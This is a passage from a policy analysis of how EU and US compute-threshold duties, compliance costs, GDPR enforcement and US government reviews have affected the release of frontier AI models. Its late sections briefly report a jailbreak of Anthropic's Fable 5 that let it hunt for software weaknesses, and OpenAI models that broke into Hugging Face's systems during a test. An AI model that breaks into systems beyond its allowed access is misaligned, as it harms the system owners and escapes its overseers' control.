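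Companies seldom publish revenue for individual models, so only rough comparisons are possible. The Future Society's highest figure, €1.4 million, is about 0.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws. A hypothetical release that adds €10 of margin per user each month would cover a cost of €981,000 within a year if it attracted about 8,200 users.

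The imaginary company in the previous section paid €5 million per model, about five times The Future Society's figure for 10^25 FLOP. If the cost were €1 million, the company's minor variant, with a margin of €3 million, would be worth releasing even if it needed its own full set of tests. The research model with no direct revenue would still need about €1 million of indirect benefits to justify its release.

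### Costs per company and costs per model

A company that already has one model above the threshold can spread part of the cost across that model and the next. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's rules for systemic-risk models, shows which costs can be shared and which can't.

| Item | How often the company pays | What another new model adds |
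|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Once, with a review at least every 12 months | Small changes |
| Risk management staff | Continuously | Some extra working time |
| Security | Continuously | Protection for another set of parameters |
| Notification | Once per model | A new notice |
| Evaluations | Before each launch and after major changes | New tests, unless earlier results still apply |
| Model report | Once per model, with updates | A new report or a joint one |

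Any company can draft the framework cheaply by copying METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain template from a non-profit that tests AI models. Staffing costs more because, under the Code, someone in senior management should monitor risk without also being in charge of research or products, and the board or a similar body should oversee the work.

Security could be the largest company-level cost. A company must at least protect its unreleased models against thieves as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It has to encrypt the parameters, check the backgrounds of staff with access and test its own defences. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions on a model has good reason to guard it anyway, so the law probably adds only part of this cost.

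Evaluations make up most of the cost per model. For each new model, the company must examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must normally take part, and after launch the company must give some of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

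American duties add much less per model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can put the required information in a system card, the safety document that many companies already publish with a new model. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership every two years and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. The law doesn't set the amount, but if the regulator cost $10 million a year to run and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million, about as much as the EU's duties cost for one model. Releasing fewer models would not obviously reduce this payment.

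### What a variant costs

Most companies offer cheaper or specialised models alongside a flagship. The Code requires less work for "similarly safe or safer" models, meaning those that are no more dangerous than a model already assessed. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed a full risk assessment and have a report with the AI Office. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

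The company then compares the two models for each risk. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different danger, scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The company can ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. A model may qualify for one risk but not another, so a variant that specialises in computer security might need new cyber tests but no new biological ones.

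For a risk on which the model qualifies, the company does not need to use outside evaluators before launch or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The Code still requires internal evaluation, but the company need not repeat earlier work that remains valid, and it can cover closely related models in one report. On The Future Society's figures for 10^25 FLOP, it would save the €138,000 for external evaluation and much of the €483,000 for internal evaluation. Compliance for a weaker variant might therefore cost a few hundred thousand euros or less.

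A more capable successor does not get this discount, so the full cost recurs with each new flagship. New companies are also at a disadvantage because, unlike established developers, they have no earlier models of their own to use as a reference. A company can use someone else's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters, which competitors will rarely share. If a reference model later loses its status, the company relying on it has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

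### Costs that are harder to price

Launch delays could easily cost more than everything in The Future Society's table. It assumed four months of extra internal evaluation at 10^25 FLOP but counted only the salaries. For the imaginary flagship, 20 business days of testing would cost about €31 million if it delayed the launch by the full 20 days.

The duties that a threshold triggers should seldom delay a release. Companies test new models for their own reasons, and they can look for outside evaluators during training. The Code also lets a company deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. None of the cost estimates measures how many days the duties actually add.

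Companies must also tell the AI Office how they plan to develop a model over the next six months and when they expect to reach higher levels of danger. Brundage objected to similar requests in the second draft because the EU had not shown that it could protect such information, and a collection of forecasts would help hackers choose their targets. He said this was among the recommendations he was least sure about. EU law requires the AI Office to keep the material confidential, and companies may remove commercial secrets from anything they publish, so the main remaining risk is a leak.

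Legal uncertainty matters most to companies slightly above the threshold. The Code's drafters assumed that its strictest rules would apply to 5 to 15 providers. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 33, and the drafters warned that there could be hundreds within a few years. A company with a modest model can't be sure how many of the rules designed for leading companies it will have to follow. The Code also calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the required work will probably grow as testing methods improve.

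Possible fines are much larger in the EU than in the United States. The hypothetical company's maximum fine under the EU Act is hundreds of times the direct cost of compliance for one model. California legislators lowered the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The lower figure is roughly what a company would spend to meet its EU duties for one new model.

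### Industry's objections

Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all told the Commerce Department that the official estimate of the burden, 5,000 hours, was far too low. He also cites a chief executive who expected costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable, but they can be too high as well as too low. Rinehart points to a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

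Critics in the industry make a stronger objection, that detailed rules fix today's testing methods in place and make companies repeat existing work in a new format. The same few experts often do the safety research and explain it to regulators, so their lost time may cost more than their salaries. Brundage partly agrees. He thought compliance was feasible but warned that rewriting system cards for the EU would waste effort and could damage safety's reputation inside companies.

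The final Code addresses some of this criticism. Companies can refer to documents they have already sent to the AI Office, and can use other methods if these achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Small companies may submit less detailed reports. But the reports must still contain much more than a short public summary would, such as at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

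If the critics are right and The Future Society's figures are ten times too low, compliance at 10^26 FLOP would cost about €14 million, still only 0.7% of the investment. At 10^25, it would cost almost €10 million, which is about 4% of The Future Society's investment figure but a quarter of a €40 million training run. Costs that high would hardly affect the largest developers, but they could deter a newcomer from training a model slightly above the EU threshold.

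### Releasing first and complying late

A company can also avoid the cost for a while by releasing a model without the required documents. The best evidence on this concerns the public summary of training data, which EU law requires for general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland looked for these summaries as enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), they report finding 39 summaries and evaluating 38. They thought another 20 models should have had one, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline.

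Most of the summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many named a common source such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version the company had used. None listed the websites the company had collected data from, although the official template calls for them.

The count of 20 is uncertain. The researchers found some summaries only by accident, so they may have missed others. It is also unclear when one summary can cover several models. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be lawful if Sol were a version of Luna without significant differences. The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

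Even so, the result suggests that many companies will release a model before their paperwork is complete. A summary is cheap compared with a safety evaluation, so cost alone can't easily explain the gaps. Weak enforcement is a more likely reason, since the Commission had only just gained the power to impose fines. Companies may be more careful with the duties above 10^25 FLOP, where a failure could lead to a forced withdrawal. The lab looked only for documents about models that were already available, so its result can't show whether the duties stopped any releases.

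## Have companies delayed or withheld models in Europe?

Companies have delayed or withheld models in Europe, but mainly because of data protection law. Four large American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine of their language models in the EU between June 2018 and May 2026. The study that counted these cases found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on models until August 2026, and since then no company appears to have publicly cited those duties as a reason for delaying or withholding a model in the EU.

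### GovAI's study of 375 releases

The fullest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A delay means that a model reached the EU or the UK later than it reached the US, and a non-release means that it reached the US but never arrived in the EU or the UK. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release, and accepted that other causes could have contributed.

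| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for a model while it ranked as the most capable | 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, on the web only | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26) add up to nearly 68. GovAI attributes 56 of these cases mainly to regulation. Of the other 12, it attributes nine to causes such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, and three are in neither group.

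The 11% average is a poor guide to how a typical developer behaves because Meta raises it. Assuming, for illustration, that Meta made a quarter of the releases, the other three companies would have delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs in the EU.

The EU delay for Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, was also only partial. People in the EU had to wait 71 days to use it through Anthropic's web app, at a time when it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by general ability. But developers in the EU could build on it through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as developers in the US. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply. Even if they had, they would be unlikely to explain the delay, because a company that held back only the web app would still be placing the model on the EU market and would have to meet them.

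Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies grew from research groups into commercial businesses, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from a wide launch, and because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

Over the whole period, the four companies together released about four models a month, so five months would bring roughly 20 releases. At the old rate of 11%, about two of those would have been late or missing in the EU, and the chance of none would be around one in ten. The companies probably release models faster now, which would make five months without a delay less likely to be luck. The Act's duties for the largest models applied throughout those months, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

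### Why data protection law caused more trouble

Europe's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using information about identifiable people. Developers train language models on huge collections of text that contain a lot of this information. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, the legal basis for training on Europeans' data was still unclear in late 2024.

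A developer can meet most of the duties above a compute threshold by hiring evaluators and writing reports, and it can estimate the bill in advance. But if a regulator decides under the GDPR that the company had no right to train on certain data, the company may be unable to correct the finished model however much it spends, because nobody can cleanly remove one person's information from its parameters. In the release formula, the threshold mostly adds a modest and fairly predictable C, while the GDPR adds a P that the company can hardly estimate.

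GovAI found that models handling images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. Concern about personal data could explain this, since photographs and recordings show identifiable people. A compute threshold applies equally to text and video models trained with the same number of operations, so it wouldn't explain the difference.

The four-point gap between the EU and the UK is harder to interpret, but the AI Act is unlikely to be the cause. The UK has no such law, though it kept data protection rules much like the GDPR when it left the Union. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten of the 96 months in the study, and no public releases were delayed in the last five. Companies could have reacted to the law before it applied, but GovAI's simpler explanation is that EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively than UK regulators and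 took longer to explain what it meant for language models.

*AI at Risk in the EU*, a legal analysis, also puts much of the blame on how authorities implement the GDPR and on the sheer quantity of EU regulation. If that is right, the AI Act's effect on releases will depend heavily on how the AI Office behaves. Two regulators with nearly the same legal text produced different delay rates, and the AI Act leaves much for the AI Office to decide, including what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation.

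### Individual products and the laws that companies blamed

The table covers several of the best-known European delays in more detail, using news reports and legal commentary from CEPA, Jackson's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) and Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The Digital Markets Act, which appears twice in the table, is an EU competition law for the largest online platforms.

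| Product | What happened in the EU | Law or concern cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google postponed the 2023 launch | Concerns of Ireland's Data Protection Commission | CEPA |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Meta withheld them in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | CEPA |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | OpenAI announced the EU launch in October 2024, after a delay | The press pointed to the AI Act's ban on some emotion recognition | Taylor Wessing |
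| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | Privacy law | Jackson |
| Google's AI Overviews | Arrived nine months after the US launch, in eight member states | EU regulation in general | Jackson |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, after a delay | Digital Markets Act | Jackson |
| Apple's Siri AI | In June 2026 Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads, with no date for a launch | Digital Markets Act | Stan |

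The only case here that involves the AI Act is Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT. Press reports linked its delayed EU launch to Article 5, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions. Taylor Wessing pointed out that this ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so its connection with a general voice assistant was unclear. The firm suggested that this might be why OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Article 5 does not depend on training compute. Its maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the duties on general-purpose models.

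Most of the delayed items are products or features, and a missing product doesn't always mean a missing model. Google left AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, out of its European search pages, but that is different from keeping the underlying model off the market. Similarly, Meta sold its smart glasses in Europe without the AI features. Some absences also extend beyond Europe. CEPA noted that YouTube's latest AI features were available only in the United States, so countries such as Canada and Japan didn't have them either.

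In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images, audio and video as well as text, in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* explained that the decision also prevented European companies from building on the new versions, because Meta distributes Llama as downloadable weights under an open licence. Meta didn't specify its concerns with EU regulators. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* attributed the decision to privacy law, since EU regulators had said that Meta might be breaking it by training on data from its social networks. Taylor Wessing also reported that Meta had blamed GDPR compliance for an earlier delay to its Llama products that summer.

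Meta did release the text-only Llama 3.1 models in the EU, and the largest of them was far above the EU threshold. Legislators had already adopted the AI Act, so Meta could foresee that the model would eventually have to comply. If the threshold had driven Meta's decision, this model should have been among the first it held back. Meta instead withheld its multimodal models from the EU, while releasing them in the UK, which has similar data protection rules.

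In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to Jackson. These models also handle images, so the decision continued the earlier pattern. The AI Act's duties on models began to apply four months later, so the Act may have been a secondary reason. But privacy law is the more likely reason, given Meta's earlier conduct.

Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe, then released a reduced version. In May 2024, Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. CEPA reports that Meta paused the plan after the Irish regulator said it violated the GDPR. The assistant eventually reached 41 European countries, but McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* describes a reduced version that offered text chat in six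 languages. Meta had not used data from EU users to train it. A record of only whether the assistant was available would not show that Europeans received less than Americans did.

### Caution or political pressure?

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal reasons for a delay, so they rely largely on what the company says publicly, and companies that dislike a law have an incentive to say it does harm. CEPA reported that many European policymakers believed companies were slowing their launches to make a political point and undermine the new rules. The companies replied that they were being prudent, and cited the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act as reasons to hesitate.

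The suspicion has some basis. In September 2024, two months after its Llama announcement, Meta drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify. The signatories told EU policymakers to modernise the GDPR or watch others build on "technologies that Europeans will not have access to". Meta gave this warning while withholding some of its own technology. According to Jackson, Meta said in February 2025 that it was ready to take its complaints about unfair regulation directly to the US president. Withholding an open-weight model is also a fairly cheap form of protest, because the company gives up little direct revenue.

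But companies also faced legal risk. The Irish regulator intervened against Meta's training plan, and its concerns led Google to postpone Bard. Meta removed features and trained its assistant without EU users' data, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted to embarrass legislators. Delay also costs companies money in a market of about 448 million people. CEPA expected most companies to find that market too valuable to ignore, and many of the delayed products were eventually released there.

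A company can easily have both motives at once. Its legal department may sincerely worry about a fine while its communications department uses that worry to the company's advantage. The announcements probably don't all reflect legal necessity alone, but it is unlikely that all these delays were for show.

If companies did exaggerate, then some of the 56 cases that GovAI attributes to regulation reflect the companies' choices more than the law. But exaggeration should make the study's result on the AI Act more convincing, because GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any of the individual releases they examined. Companies that wanted legislators to weaken the Act had a strong incentive to point to a model it had kept out of Europe. They did complain about the Act in general terms, and Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*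 lists it among the most commonly cited reasons for late launches.

Consumer and privacy groups dispute that a delay is necessarily a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that if a company can't guarantee that its product is lawful, "consumers are not missing out", because the product isn't yet safe to sell in the EU. Regulation can also change how a model is trained without stopping its release. Jackson gives the example of X, Elon Musk's social network, which agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court.

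Věra Jourová, then a European Commissioner, accepted that some products would arrive "one, two months, half a year later" in Europe in return for greater confidence that they would benefit people. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus falls within that range. The 18-month wait for Meta's assistant is three times the longest delay she described, and her range doesn't cover the multimodal Llama models, which Meta withheld. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when designing and applying AI rules.

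### Effects that a comparison with the United States would miss

The study covers very little of the period that matters for compute thresholds. Only its last ten months fell under the AI Act's duties on models, and all of it preceded enforcement. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. The study begins in 2018, when language models used a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, so many of its 375 releases are not evidence of how companies treat models above the threshold.

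Using US release dates as the baseline misses delays that EU law causes in both places. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, spends April on tests that EU law requires and launches everywhere in May. The tests delayed the model by a month for both Europeans and Americans, but the comparison shows no delay because both received it on the same day. This could happen in practice because large companies often prefer a single worldwide launch. Since January 2026, the US baseline has also included California's own threshold duties.

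The data also can't include models that a company released nowhere, never trained, or made smaller to stay under a threshold. A newcomer with no compliance staff and few European customers might skip the EU more readily, but the study covers only four companies, all of them large, so its data wouldn't show this.

Janssen and co-authors studied Android apps in Google's store before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that more apps disappeared (exit) and fewer new ones arrived (entry). The fall in entry is the more useful comparison here because nobody can list the apps that developers decided not to build, so researchers can only infer them from a drop in launches. GovAI compared places where a model was or wasn't available, so its method measures something closer to exit from one market.

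A compute threshold should have a much smaller effect on large AI models than the GDPR had on apps. One person can build an app in a few weeks and earn almost nothing from it, so even a day of legal work may make it not worth keeping. Complying with the threshold duties costs little compared with building a large model. The GDPR also applies to small developers, who mostly fall below compute thresholds.

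Researchers would also struggle to detect an effect on the number of large models, because there are so few. An app store has so many products that a change in how often new ones appear stands out. With only a few dozen models above the threshold, if two or three were missing, it would be hard to rule out a change of strategy, a failed training run or a late delivery of chips as the cause.

### Since enforcement began in August 2026

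The threshold duties should be more likely to delay a release now than at any time covered by GovAI's data. The law firm McCann FitzGerald told companies in its *AI Act Round-Up* to be prepared for information requests. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan, and a late request could delay the launch.

Since 2 August 2026, no company appears to have publicly given the AI Act as its reason for delaying or withholding a generally available model in the EU. Apple's Siri AI is still the most prominent European absence of the year, but Apple announced it in June, and its dispute with the Commission concerns the Digital Markets Act. Apple says regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing the feature to iPhones and iPads.

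Meta released a model called Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. One possible reason for Meta to hesitate is that the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. But Meta's indecision about the weights doesn't show that it has decided to keep the model out of Europe.

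Four months without a reported case is weak evidence of no effect. Companies don't usually publish planned launch dates, so a model could launch three weeks late without outsiders noticing. Older models are also still in their transition period. The lack of reports does make a large or deliberate withdrawal less likely, because a company that left the EU over the Act would have trouble hiding it from its customers, and would have little reason to hide it if it wanted the law changed.

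In 2026, some of the most capable models reached European institutions late, for other reasons. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, three months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners. The delay concerned which organisations Anthropic admitted to a restricted programme and when, not a public launch.

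GovAI had already noticed this change in the first half of the year. Companies released GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind only to approved organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

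## What has government review before release done in the United States?

In the summer of 2026, a federal review delayed the public launch of one family of American models by 13 days. A separate Commerce Department order took another model off the market for 19 days. Officials acted because the models were good at hacking, and nobody cited the amount of compute used to train them.

None of the four compute-threshold laws requires a company to wait for officials before releasing a model. The American cases are a useful comparison because they suggest how long government intervention delays a release.

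### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May because, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models.

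The review starts with a classified test of a model's advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model reaches the level that makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and the two sides choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

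The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the release to partners. The total delay could exceed 30 days, or be close to zero if officials test the model while the developer is still running its own tests. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for the access period in their release schedules.

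The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can't predict the result of a secret test on an untrained model, so it has no obvious way to stay just under the limit. It may learn that the model is subject to review only after paying for most of the training, when waiting a few weeks costs far less than abandoning the model. This kind of review will probably mostly delay finished models and do little to persuade companies to train smaller ones.

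The White House completed the framework by its August deadline. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to opt in. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

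### Four restricted releases

The table compares the main cases. Only GPT-5.6 gives a clear measure of how long a government review delayed a launch.

| Model | Who restricted it | Main concern | Effect on public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Anthropic, by its own choice | Hacking ability | No general release from April |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Commerce Department | A way around the model's safeguards | Unavailable from 12 June to 1 July |
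| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (OpenAI) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Hacking ability | Limited preview from 26 June, general release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI, by its own choice, with a voluntary government review | Hacking ability | Delay of several weeks, until September |

### How Fable 5 disappeared and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also supplied Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards, to trusted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department barred people who were not US citizens from using either model, under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

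Amazon had reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that let the model search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day.

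Officials also eased the limits on Mythos 5 around then, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). Mythos 5 had never been open to the general public, so its return didn't change the number of public models.

The Fable 5 case was a withdrawal, since the model was already on sale when the government acted. Its closest European equivalent is the Commission's power to request that a company restrict or recall a model, which is a much heavier burden than filing a safety report. But the case probably also affected later launches, because other developers saw what could happen if they released a model officials considered unsafe.

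### The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

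OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had approved the release.

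On 26 June, Altman posted that OpenAI was launching a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That puts the delay at 13 days.

The request delayed the general release of all three models until 9 July, although only Sol, the most capable, advanced the state of the art. A review prompted by one model can therefore delay cheaper, weaker models in the same product family, as happened with Terra and Luna.

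OpenAI did use the time. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before the general launch. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). It is hard to judge from this whether the wait made the model safer.

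The hypothetical flagship model discussed earlier earned about €1.1 million a day in the EU, so a 13-day delay there would cost its owner about €14 million. That is roughly 14 times the estimated direct cost of EU compliance for a new model, but less than 4% of the flagship's annual margin of €400 million. A company wouldn't abandon a major release over a delay of this length.

### Was the review really voluntary?

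A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary and said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default".

Critics on both the left and the right dispute the official account. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the system involuntary preapproval.

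The critics have the better argument about incentives. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best public model offline. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it would have risked a similar order and a much longer interruption. The action against Anthropic raised P, the expected penalty in the release formula, for anyone who ignored a request. We don't know whether OpenAI would have agreed without that example.

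Both companies asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic called for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. A published standard could reduce the delay even if it required more tests, because developers could start those tests earlier.

### When companies hold models back themselves

In April, two months before the executive order, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. No agency had ordered the restriction, which helped to prompt the executive order.

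OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in the summer. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

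OpenAI still wanted to sell the model widely. Altman said in August that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, as Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026) reported. OpenAI released Astra with more safeguards and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A count of public models would include Astra, although the public version was more restricted than the testers' version.

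Compute-threshold laws may have contributed to the delay. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that ignored its own rule about dangerous models could face a fine. But OpenAI had its framework before the California law took effect, and it attributed the delay to the risk of cyberattacks. Its own safety rules and the recent break-in are more likely reasons than a maximum fine of $1 million.

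### What happened to later releases?

Astra also went through the government's voluntary review. Altman called it a "productive process" on 2 September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations the next day. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers were due to get it "in the coming days". Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published how long the review took. OpenAI was already delaying the release for its own reasons, so the review may have added no time.

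Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the same week. There seems to be no public record of whether officials reviewed those updates, or how long any review took. Later in September, OpenAI pulled another release because of security worries. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late. The security worries could have come from the company, its customers or the government, so this case can't be attributed to the federal review.

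Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a typical waiting time, and they are unlikely to learn much more soon. The 13 days for GPT-5.6 may not be representative, because the framework did not yet exist and officials were improvising.

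### Why a reporting duty should cause less delay

The release of GPT-5.6 had to wait because officials wanted to test the model first. A reporting duty doesn't include such testing, and a company can prepare most of the paperwork during training, since it knows roughly how much compute it will use.

OpenAI was ready to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, its original launch date. The California and EU duties already applied by then, although the Commission could not yet impose fines, and the model was almost certainly large enough to be covered by at least the EU's. The threshold duties therefore can't account for the 13-day delay that followed. They could have led OpenAI to set a later original date, but OpenAI has not said that they did.

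A reporting duty could still lead to a delay if a regulator read the report and decided to intervene. The Commission has had the power to restrict models since August, and a notification or safety report could alert it to a dangerous one. How long the delay lasted would then depend on how quickly the Commission tested the model and whether the company could fix the problem, as it did with Fable 5.

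Governments could also combine the two approaches. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish a compute or capability limit, so that developers know whether to expect a review. If the government chose a compute limit and held each model above it for testing, crossing it could delay a launch by weeks. That would give developers a reason to train models just below the limit, which the current secret test doesn't.

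## Do developers keep models below the threshold?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers shrink their models to stay below a compute threshold. Public data show no sign of it, but they are too sparse and inaccurate to rule it out. The cost of the duties suggests that shrinking a model would be worthwhile only for developers planning a training run slightly above the threshold. If their runs grow as fast as the industry leaders', they would be too far above the threshold within months for this to remain worthwhile.

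A trimmed model still reaches the public, so bunching would make some public models less capable without reducing their number.

### Why a small cut can pay

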